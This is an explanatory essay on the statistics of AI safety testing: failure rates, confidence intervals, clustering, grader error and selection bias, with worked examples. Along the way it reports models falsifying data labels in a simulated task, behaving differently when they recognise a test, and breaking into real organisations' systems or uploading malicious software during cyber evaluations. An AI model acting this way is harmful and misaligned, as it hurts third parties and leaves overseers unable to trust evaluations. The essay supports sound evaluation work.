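# Small samples of human raters and red-team testers as evidence of how deployed AI models behave

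## What a small test is asked to show about a deployed model

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each new model before releasing it. Some of these tests rely on people. Raters judge the model's answers, for example as safe or unsafe, and red-team testers write prompts meant to make the model misbehave. The company then publishes the results, usually in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. Readers take these results as evidence of how the model will behave once millions of people use it.

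### Who does the testing, and what they report

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 400 external testers and experts put in over 5,000 hours, or roughly twelve hours each. One group of 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to get help with planning violent attacks. For each prompt, they saw two anonymous answers side by side, one from the reasoning version of GPT-5 and one from an older model, o3, and rated which was safer. GPT-5 won 65.1% of the comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 63.7% to 66.5%. Two other outside groups spent two weeks on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read, and reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable.

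More than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI update how ChatGPT handles users in distress, according to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists four private red-teaming organisations that looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company organizes tests by outsiders. Staff generally first decide which risks to prioritize, then recruit people with relevant professions, languages or regional backgrounds. The testers get access to a version of the model, which may be an early snapshot without all the safeguards of the finished product. Their instructions range from open exploration to a fixed list of topics. For each finding,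 they typically record the prompt and answer, a category, and a severity rating with reasons. Employees also do some red-teaming, but *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that they may understand the technology well and have little training in languages, history, law or ethics. This presumably narrows the range of failures they would think to look for.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations run on thousands of examples with a deployed model that might process billions of queries every day. If a model handles a billion queries a day and fails once in a million, it fails about a thousand times a day. A test of 5,000 queries drawn at random from the same traffic would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of including even one failure. Estimating failures that rare requires its own forecasting methods. For failures of any frequency, though,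 evaluators must first define the quantity the test is meant to estimate.

### The failure rate

The input distribution is the full mix of prompts and conversations that a deployed model receives, each weighted by how often it occurs. Write $D(x)$ for the share of a particular prompt $x$, where $x$ includes the whole conversation up to the user's latest message. Language models answer with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs; write $M(y \mid x)$ for the probability of output $y$. Finally, let $F(x,y)$ equal 1 if the output counts as a failure and 0 if it does not. Whatever makes that decision, whether a person, a rule or another model, is the grader. The failure rate is the expected value of $F$ over both sources of chance:

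$$
r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(\cdot \mid x)}\,[F(x,y)] = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x), \qquad p(x) = \sum_y M(y \mid x)\,F(x,y).
$$

The elicitation probability $p(x)$ is the chance that prompt $x$ produces the failure when the model answers it once. A hypothetical service with three kinds of prompt shows how the terms combine.

| Kind of prompt | Share of use | Elicitation probability | Contribution to the failure rate |
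|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 99% | 0.01% | 0.0099% |
| Sensitive topics | 0.9% | 1% | 0.0090% |
| Deliberate attacks | 0.1% | 30% | 0.0300% |
| All prompts | 100% | | 0.0489% |

The model fails in about 49 of every 100,000 conversations, and about 60% of those failures come from the one prompt in a thousand that is an attack. Anyone who misjudges the share of attacks will therefore misjudge the failure rate almost in proportion, even if they have measured the model's response to attacks accurately.

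A model's failure rate depends on what counts as a failure and on the unit being graded. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, define a separate rate for each category of misbehaviour and grade only the final assistant turn. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI found that the non-reasoning version's share of claims containing any error was 26% lower than its predecessor's, while its share of responses containing a major error was 44% lower.

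### Four samples in one test

Nobody can observe $D$ and $M$ in full before release, so a test uses a sample of prompts from $D$ and a sample of outputs from $M$. It also samples two things that do not appear in the formula, namely the people who write the prompts and judge the answers, and the period in which they do it, with its particular users, news and product version.

A large sample of one of these does not make up for a small sample of another. The simplest case has $n$ randomly chosen prompts, each answered $m$ times. The variance of the estimated failure rate $\hat r$ is then

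$$
\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_x[p(x)]}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[p(x)(1-p(x))]}{nm}.
$$

Collecting more answers per prompt reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from which prompts were sampled. Suppose a tenth of all prompts produce a failure half the time and the rest never do, so the true failure rate is 5%. With 50 prompts answered once each, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate) is 3.1 percentage points. Having the model answer each of those prompts a thousand times produces 50,000 outputs to grade but lowers the standard error only to 2.1 points. A thousand different prompts, answered once each, would reduce it to 0.7 points.

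In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI warns that its confidence intervals for tests of dangerous capabilities can be too narrow when the set of problems is very small. It computes the intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, which leaves out much of the variation between problems.

The choice of testers raises the same difficulty. The interval around the 65.1% from the violent-attack exercise is about as wide as one would expect from 4,450 independent ratings, which would be nearly 180 from each of the 25 testers. OpenAI adjusted the ratings by conversation and by user, but if the interval treats them as independent, it mainly describes how much the result might change if the same 25 people rated more answers. The result from another 25 people, with other ideas about how to plan an attack, might differ by much more. IMDA (2026), the Singapore government body behind a public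 red-teaming challenge, gives a comparison in which success took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English but was instant in Khmer, with one simple question. A large team of English speakers would have had little chance of discovering the weakness in Khmer, however many prompts they wrote.

Automation lets a small group of testers produce a very large sample of outputs. Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 with more than 70 of its own experts, then used software to expand the work to almost a million adversarial conversations across 18 areas of harm. These conversations included only attacks that the experts and their software could generate over a few weeks, on versions of the model that were still changing.

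Time is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a test usually covers only one period and so cannot show how much results vary between periods. This variation becomes visible after release. For the typical category of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, rates varied more during one model's time in service than between models, although changes to the product's instructions explain an unknown part of this.

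### Possible, how often, and more often than what

Test results can support three kinds of claim, which need very different evidence: that a failure is possible, that it occurs at a given rate, and that one model fails more often than another.

Suppose a tester publishes one genuine transcript in which a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller for a child. The transcript shows that the failure is possible. The prompt's elicitation probability is above zero, and so is the failure rate if real users might send that prompt. But the transcript is little evidence of how high the failure rate is. A model that gets the dose wrong half the time would soon produce such a transcript. A model that gets it wrong once in a million conversations would probably produce one too if a million people asked, since the chance of at least one failure is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 63%.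 To distinguish the two models, we would need to know how many conversations went well, and nobody publishes those conversations.

A rate needs a denominator, and its cases must come from the population the claim is about. One experiment in the GPT-6 Astra card contains all three kinds of claim: that a model can do something, how often it does it, and whether it does it more often than another model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave models a simulated research task and counted how often they falsified data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. Any one of the 17 runs would have been enough to show that Astra can falsify labels. A hundred runs of Sol are also plenty to show that it falsifies labels more often than Astra on this task, because its rate was more than 200 times Astra's.

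The 0.17% rate, however, is specific to a particular wording of a particular task. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs whose prompts explained the harm inaccurate data would do. How often it falsifies data for its actual users therefore depends on how often they give it tasks of that sort. Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because Astra's reasoning often showed awareness of being tested and the time for testing was short.

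A test that finds no failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate if its prompts are a random sample from the right population, but no test can show that a failure is impossible. In one experiment, Astra never attacked the decoy servers that OpenAI had planted next to its assigned target. OpenAI notes that this result does not show that the model would respect every such boundary in real use.

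### Representative and adversarial samples

A representative sample includes each part of the population in proportion to its share. The usual way to get one is to draw at random from real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT traffic. Even their sample represents only part of OpenAI's business, because they had to leave out corporate customers, outside developers and any conversation with an attached file.

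An adversarial sample consists of prompts that somebody chose or wrote because they are likely to make the model fail. In the invented service above, 100 random prompts would produce 0.05 failures on average, and 100 attack prompts would produce 30. The adversarial sample is therefore very good for finding out what can go wrong, while the random one is almost useless for that purpose. However, the percentage of failures in an adversarial sample no longer estimates $r$. A test with equal numbers of ordinary, sensitive and attack prompts would report a failure rate of 10.3%, which is 211 times the true figure.

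System cards contain a good deal of adversarial material, which OpenAI labels as such. The Astra card's main safety benchmark consists of difficult cases from real use that earlier models had not handled well, and OpenAI states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Selecting cases this way can also bias comparisons between models. One set of jailbreak prompts in the same card came from attacker programs instructed to break earlier GPT models. The earlier models naturally do worse on these prompts, as OpenAI acknowledges, and part of the gap reflects how the prompts were produced.

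Raw counts are even harder to interpret. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) cautions that a higher number of harmful outputs does not necessarily mean a more dangerous system, because the company may have tested more widely. Likewise, we cannot tell whether 47 findings on prompt injection is a high or low number without knowing how many attempts testers made and of what kind.

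Sometimes the population of interest is the mix of attacks that real adversaries will try. NIST, the American standards agency, presents public red-teaming competitions as a better way to measure how well defences will withstand real-world adversaries. The contestants' attack success rate, the share of attack goals they achieve, could estimate the real adversaries' rate only if the contestants tried a similar mix of attacks.

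### Reliability and validity

Two questions apply to any number that comes out of such a test. Reliability concerns whether we would get the same number again with fresh prompts, fresh outputs, other raters and another week. Validity concerns whether it is the right number, the one that the claim is about. Statisticians make a similar division when they split the expected squared error of an estimate into two parts:

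$$
\mathbb{E}[(\hat r - r)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(\hat r) + (\mathbb{E}[\hat r] - r)^2.
$$

A bigger sample reduces the variance but not the squared bias, the term on the right. If the invented service above ran its equal-parts test on ten million prompts, it would get 10.3% every time and still be wrong about the failure rate by a factor of 211. A random sample of 100 real conversations would estimate the failure rate without bias, but it is so small that the estimate would usually be zero.

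A model can also bias the results if it recognises a test and behaves better because of it, and repeating the test won't remove that bias. Williams and colleagues had a language model sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

To check an automated grader of factual accuracy for GPT-5, OpenAI had people judge the same claims independently, and the two agreed 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, so they kept it. They needed this review because an agreement rate measures only whether two judges are consistent with each other, and either or both may be wrong.

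## What a small random sample can say about a failure rate

In the easiest case to analyse, which few companies can arrange, evaluators draw $n$ conversations at random from the input distribution, let the model answer each one once, and grade every answer correctly. Each conversation then has the same chance $r$, the failure rate, of producing a failure, independently of the others. Even under these conditions, a small sample is consistent with a wide range of failure rates.

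### When the test finds no failures

The chance that one conversation goes well is $1-r$, so the chance that all $n$ go well is $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper limit $r_u$ is the failure rate at which a clean result would have had exactly a 5% chance:

$$
(1-r_u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_u = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.
$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It holds because $\ln(0.05)\approx -3$ and, when $r$ is small, $\ln(1-r)\approx -r$.

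Medical researchers have used this calculation for decades because trials of new treatments are often small. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use the exact version to decide how many patients a first trial needs. The cancer drug cisplatin can cause irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at an initial dose. If seven patients take a protective treatment with cisplatin and none loses hearing, we can be 90% confident that the rate with the new treatment is below 31%. The trial shows very little else, and Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless.

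For a chatbot, 300 conversations without a failure put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate. A model that fails in 1% of conversations would produce 10,000 failures in every million. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, evaluators would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure. At two minutes each, grading them would take one person 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 conversations.

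If the failure rate is $r$, the chance of seeing at least one failure in a random sample of $n$ cases is $1-(1-r)^n$.

| Conversations | 95% upper limit if none fails | Chance of seeing a failure if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of seeing a failure if the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 26% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | over 99.9% | 63% |
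| 300,000 | 0.0010% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A test of 1,000 conversations would miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations about nine times out of ten. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons to remember the $3/n$ rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. The same advice applies when a test of an AI model finds no failures.

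The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. That probability would also depend on how plausible different failure rates were before the test.

### Intervals for small counts

Most error bars in machine learning come from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended them for language model evaluations, where scores often appeared with no error bars at all. For $k$ failures in $n$ conversations, with $\hat r = k/n$, the 95% interval is

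$$
\hat r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}}.
$$

If none of 300 conversations contains a failure, $\hat r$ is zero and the interval has zero width, as though the sample had proved that the model never fails. If one of the 300 contains a failure, the interval starts at −0.32%, which is impossible because a failure rate can't be negative.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, responded to this recommendation by simulating tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true success rates and counting how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

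Bowyer and colleagues spread the true rates evenly between 0 and 100%, but safety tests mostly concern rates near zero, where the method does far worse. If the true failure rate is 1% and the test has 100 conversations, there is a 37% chance that none of them fails. The interval is then just the number zero, which misses the true rate, so intervals calculated this way contain the true rate only about 63% of the time.

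The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Miller recommends the method for evaluations with a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works well with thousands. But the sample also needs to contain a reasonable number of failures, and even a large sample may not if failures are rare. With 10,000 conversations and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of failures is again one, so the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

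Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the coverage of the normal interval is erratic and that the textbook rules for when to use it are unreliable. Several alternatives are easy to compute. The Clopper-Pearson, or exact, interval uses the binomial distribution itself and includes every rate under which the observed count would not be too unlikely. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is somewhat wider than necessary. Wilson's interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from $\hat r$, so it does not shrink to a single point when $\hat r$ is zero.

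A Bayesian interval comes from updating a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, with the results. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the updated distribution is $\mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\,1+n-k)$, and the interval covers its central 95%.

| Method | No failures in 300 | One failure in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.32% to 0.99% |
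| Wilson | 0% to 1.26% | 0.06% to 1.86% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 1.22% | 0.01% to 1.84% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.01% to 1.22% | 0.08% to 1.84% |

The upper limits for no failures are above 1% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for the upper tail, so the limit is roughly $3.7/n$ instead of the $3/n$ given by the rule of three. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval, but any of the three alternatives would do here because they hardly differ.

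A Bayesian interval gives the probability that the failure rate lies within a certain range, but that probability depends on the prior, even when choosing between priors that statisticians describe as noninformative. After 300 conversations without a failure, the uniform prior implies a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.99%. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near zero and near one, implies a 95% probability that it is below 0.64%. The expected number of failures in the next million conversations is about 3,300 under the uniform prior and 1,700 under the Jeffreys prior.

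Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, cite such conflicts as a reason to put real knowledge into the prior. A uniform prior implies that, before any testing, a failure rate above 50% is as likely as one below it, and nobody believes this of a model whose predecessor failed once in 10,000 conversations. They also warn that using an upper limit to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. For example, a company that tested one model on 300 conversations and another on 3,000, with no failures in either, would get upper limits of 1% and 0.1%. If it chose the model with the lower limit, it would just be choosing the one it had tested more.

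If evaluators use an informative prior that firmly assumes a new model resembles its predecessor, 300 conversations without a failure will hardly change their estimate, and their conclusion will rest mostly on that assumption. The assumption is reasonable when the update is minor, but much harder to justify for a model with new training or new abilities, which is usually the kind people most want to test.

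### Conversations that fail together

All of these formulas treat conversations as independent. In practice one tester usually contributes many of them, and conversations with the same author tend to succeed or fail together, because the author has a certain style and knows certain tricks. Let each tester contribute $m$ conversations, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations by the same tester. Each conversation then shares some of its luck with $m-1$ others, and the variance of the estimated failure rate grows by the design effect:

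$$
\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{r(1-r)}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho], \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.
$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent conversations that would give the same precision as the actual sample. If 20 testers have 50 conversations each and $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect is $1+49\times0.1=5.9$, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ for the 1,000 conversations is about 169. To reach an effective sample size of 1,000 at 50 conversations per tester, the company would need 118 testers.

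A correlation of 0.1 or 0.2 is large enough to matter. Suppose one person in twenty knows a trick that makes the model fail in a fifth of their conversations, and nobody else ever causes a failure. The failure rate is then 1% and $\rho$ is 0.19. A company that recruits 20 testers at random has a 36% chance of recruiting nobody who knows the trick. It would then see no failures in 1,000 conversations and, using the formula for independent trials, report an upper limit of 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate.

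The company could not discover this problem from its own data, because evaluators estimate $\rho$ by comparing how much outcomes vary between testers with how much they vary within each tester's conversations, and when nothing fails there is no variation to compare. The same 1,000 clean conversations give an upper limit of 0.3% if $\rho$ is zero, about 1.8% if it is 0.1, and 14% if it is 1. In the last case, each tester's conversations all turn out the same way, so the sample is equivalent to only 20 independent conversations.

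When a sample contains failures, evaluators can calculate a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlations observed within each group. Miller did this for reading tests with several questions about each passage. On one, DROP, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. But the method needs many groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on clustered errors were still too narrow for small samples.

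In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) gave a small mathematics model 100 school problems, drawn either from 100 different templates or from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Over repeated draws, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 with 10. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both designs, but they contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with 10.

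Qiu then tried to repair the intervals by resampling whole templates, using only the problems in the sample, which raised coverage in the second design to 85%. For a benchmark of programming tasks, he also tried samples of 40 tasks that all came from one software repository. Resampling whole repositories gave intervals that never contained the true score, because a sample from one repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

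Estimating $\rho$ from other data worked. Qiu estimated it from a separate set of mathematics questions and, for the programming tasks, from the published results of ten other systems. With the wider intervals, coverage returned to between 93% and 98% in the concentrated samples.

Evaluators of a new chatbot could do something similar with results from earlier models, or with milder, more common failures. They should probably try a range of values for $\rho$. Qiu's typical $\rho$ was 0.74 for templates and 0.037 for repositories, so a value from one kind of group is a poor guide to another. Qiu also studied right and wrong answers, which were both fairly common, whereas rare failures that depend on a particular trick may cluster more strongly.

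### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

A large sample can have the same problem. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In three incidents, Claude's task was to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but there was, and Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

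If we treat the runs as independent, three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 2.1 per 100,000, with an exact 95% interval from 0.4 to 6.2. The rate is less certain than this interval suggests, because it depends on whether we count incidents or runs. Four runs of the same evaluation attacked the same company, so the three incidents involved six runs. Counting runs gives a rate of 4.3 per 100,000, with an interval from 1.6 to 9.3.

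Neither interval is very informative, because the failures had a common cause. Anthropic traced all of them to a misunderstanding with one outside partner, Irregular, whose environments had live internet access that neither company knew about. According to SC Media, Irregular later attributed its customers' disclosures, including one from OpenAI, to the same issue in one evaluation scenario. Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each incident, so the accounts may divide the cases differently, but both indicate a shared fault.

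It helps to write the failure rate as a product:

$$
P(\text{attack on a real system}) = P(\text{live internet}) \times P(\text{attack} \mid \text{live internet}).
$$

The second factor may be large. Anthropic later simulated the setting in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how far these simulations carry over to the real world, but the results suggest that the behaviour was common in an unusual environment. The estimate of 2 per 100,000 averages over that kind of environment and many others where the failure had little or no chance to occur.

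The first factor depends on how often an evaluation partner leaves a connection open by mistake. The review contains roughly one observation of that, however many runs went through the faulty environments. The 141,006 runs are therefore weak evidence about a future test programme with a different partner and configuration. The rate of such incidents could be close to zero if the fault never recurs, or thousands of times higher than the estimate if it recurs in a heavily used environment.

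In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July review had used an AI agent to search for and gather the transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. The total is now four incidents in seven runs, all from evaluations built by the same partner.

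The additional case came from transcripts that the first search had missed, so the calculation needs a new denominator as well as a 4 in place of the 3. Four incidents fall within the original confidence interval, which extended to nearly nine when read as a count, but that does not correct for the missed transcripts, because the interval reflects only chance variation in which runs failed.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including logs from training and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Dividing 4 by 481 million gives about 1 in 120 million, roughly 2,500 times lower than the July estimate. The estimate fell because the search covered more transcripts, not because Claude had become safer. Most of the added transcripts presumably came from settings where this failure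 could hardly arise, so they provided little evidence about the settings where it could.

### Errors in grading

A second kind of error survives any amount of sampling. Graders make mistakes, whether they are people or models. Let the true positive rate, TPR, be the share of real failures that the grader flags, and the false positive rate, FPR, the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The expected result of a test is then

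$$
r_{\text{measured}} = \mathrm{TPR}\times r + \mathrm{FPR}\times(1-r).
$$

Suppose an excellent grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless answers. If 10 in every 100,000 conversations are true failures, the grader flags 9 of them, along with about 100 harmless answers. The measured rate is then about 109 per 100,000, about eleven times the true rate.

The test would also barely detect progress. If the company halved the true failure rate to 5 per 100,000, the measured rate would fall from 109 to about 104.

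We could solve the formula for $r$ and correct the estimate:

$$
r = \frac{r_{\text{measured}}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.
$$

Correcting the measured rate of a rare failure for false positives requires an extremely accurate estimate of the false positive rate (FPR). If the measured rate is 109 per 100,000, the corrected rate is 21 per 100,000 with an assumed FPR of 0.09%, but about −1 per 100,000 with an assumed FPR of 0.11%.

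Evaluators need to check the grader on many harmless answers to learn its false positive rate this accurately, and the zero-failure bound applies to this check too. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical tests for very rare conditions, considers a test that has produced no false positives in 13,000 healthy people, for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the false positive rate is zero, every positive result is correct. If it is 1 in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are correct. Under the rule of three, the rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000, in which case fewer than 2% would be correct.

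The remedy is to have people, or a more careful grader, review everything the first grader flags. In the example, they would review 109 of every 100,000 answers and confirm 9, which gives an estimate only slightly too low. Anthropic's wider search worked this way. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, almost 2%, and Claude then reviewed those.

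Reviewing flagged cases does not find the failures that were never flagged. If a grader catches only half of all failures, 300 conversations without a flag are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2%, not 1%. The missed failures may also include some of the worst ones. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

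Grading errors distort comparisons too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of two systems that each fail in exactly half of all attacks. An automated judge has an overall accuracy of 80% on both. Yet one system has an expected attack success rate of 0.60 and the other 0.46. This can happen because the judge makes different mistakes on each. For the first system, the numbers imply a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30:

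$$
0.90\times0.5+0.30\times0.5=0.60.
$$

For the second system, they imply 0.76 and 0.16, which gives 0.46. A safety team that relied on this judge would wrongly conclude that the second system was considerably safer, and a bigger sample would make the team more confident in that conclusion.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook safe responses from Claude 2.1 for harmful ones, an error they rarely made with other models. They recommend that evaluators report a judge's error rates separately for each system, because equal overall accuracy across systems is not enough.

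### Common failures and large differences

Small random samples can still be useful. If a model fails in 10% of conversations, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one failure. If evaluators see 30 failures in 100 conversations, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 22% to 40%. That range is wide, but if the failures were, say, wrong doses from a medical chatbot, any rate within it would be enough reason to delay the release.

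Small samples can also be enough to compare two models, particularly if both answer the same prompts. Some prompts are harder than others for almost any model, and when we take the difference between the two models on each prompt, much of this shared difficulty cancels out. Miller shows that the variance of the difference is

$$
\mathrm{Var}(\hat r_A-\hat r_B)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(s_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A,s_B)}{n},
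$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores on a prompt. If both models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance at no extra cost.

Suppose that model A fails on 30 of 100 prompts and model B fails on 10 of the same prompts. They both fail on 8, so A alone fails on 22 and B alone fails on 2. If the models were equally reliable, each of those 24 prompts would be as likely to be failed by A as by B, and a split at least as lopsided as 22 to 2 would occur in about one in 28,000 tests. A hundred prompts are plenty to tell the models apart here, provided that the grader treats both alike.

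The same method needs far more data when both models rarely fail. Evaluators would need roughly 235,000 independent conversations from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000. Giving both models the same prompts would help little unless they tended to fail on the same ones.

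## Prompts chosen by testers compared with prompts from real use

The calculations so far assume that evaluators draw conversations at random from real use, but most testers write or pick prompts because they expect the model to fail on them. The failure rate they measure then differs from the real one by an amount that the formulas for random samples leave out. Even a tiny correlation between a prompt being chosen and the model failing on it is enough to make this difference very large.

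### Meng's identity

Statisticians know this problem from surveys and official records. A random survey might cover 5% of a population, while an administrative database covers a non-random 80%. To compare their reliability, Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error of a sample average that applies to any sample, however it was selected.

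Suppose a service has $N$ conversations in a month and $n$ of them are in a test, so the sampled fraction is $f=n/N$. For each conversation, let $G$ equal 1 if the model fails and 0 if it does not, and let $R$ equal 1 if the conversation is in the test and 0 otherwise. The measured rate $\hat r$ is the average of $G$ over the test, and the true rate $r$ is its average over all $N$ conversations. If we pick one of the $N$ at random, then

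$$
\hat r - r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[RG]}{\mathbb{E}[R]} - \mathbb{E}[G] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,G)}{f}.
$$

A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Substituting these gives the identity:

$$
\hat r - r = \rho_{R,G}\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma_G .
$$

Here $\rho_{R,G}$ is the correlation between being selected and failing, and $\sigma_G=\sqrt{r(1-r)}$ measures how much outcomes vary. The identity is exact if the grader is right about every conversation. To apply it to testers' prompts, we have to treat each prompt as a stand-in for some real conversation.

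In the invented service from the first section, the true failure rate is 0.0489%, but a test with equal numbers of ordinary, sensitive and attack prompts gives 10.3%. If the test has 300 prompts and the service handles a billion conversations, the square root is about 1,826 and $\sigma_G$ is 0.022. A correlation of only 0.0025 then produces the whole error, a 211-fold overestimate. Meng warns against judging such correlations by intuition, because a very small sampled fraction limits how large they can be. Even if the model had failed on all 300 prompts, the correlation would have been only 0.025.

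Random sampling works because it makes the correlation even smaller, typically $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, or about 0.00003 for a billion conversations. The error divided by the standard error of a random sample of the same size is $\sqrt{N-1}\,\rho_{R,G}$, which is 81 in this example. For a given correlation, this ratio is therefore larger for a service with more conversations.

Meng applied the identity to the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. If the electorate were evenly split, the estimate would be off by 2.5 percentage points, while the usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.06 points.

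Meng stresses that the correlation depends on what the data are for. The 300 prompts in the example would give the company about 31 failures to study, but they are less useful than one random conversation for estimating the failure rate, because an estimate of zero would be much closer to the truth than their 10.3%.

Evaluators can't estimate $\rho_{R,G}$ from the test alone, because every prompt in the test was selected. Pollsters can calculate it after an election, once they know the true result, and use it to judge how wrong the next poll might be. An AI company can do the same after deploying a model, by measuring the failure rate in real use and comparing it with earlier test results.

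### Reweighting by known shares of traffic

If a company knows how its traffic divides into kinds of use, it can correct the mix. Let $W_k$ be the share of traffic of kind $k$ and $\hat r_k$ the failure rate among the $n_k$ test prompts of that kind. The reweighted estimate and its variance are

$$
\hat r_w=\sum_k W_k\hat r_k,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat r_w)=\sum_k W_k^2\,\frac{r_k(1-r_k)}{n_k}.
$$

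This correction removes the bias from the equal-parts test. With 100 prompts of each kind, however, the standard error is 0.10 percentage points, about twice the failure rate. Ordinary requests contribute 99% of the variance because they make up nearly all the traffic and 100 of them are too few to measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 precisely. Dividing the 300 prompts into 264 ordinary, 24 sensitive and 12 attacks would give the lowest standard error, 0.065 points. A random sample of 300 would have a standard error of 0.13 points, so choosing more of the risky prompts helps if the company corrects for it afterwards.

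The correction fails for kinds of use that the test never covered, since there is no $\hat r_k$ to multiply by their share. Suppose 1% of traffic is conversations of a kind no tester thought of, and the test measures the other 99% perfectly. The overall failure rate could then be anywhere from 0.048%, if the model never fails in those conversations, to 1.05%, if it always does. A company that leaves them out assumes that the model fails in them about as often as in the rest of its traffic.

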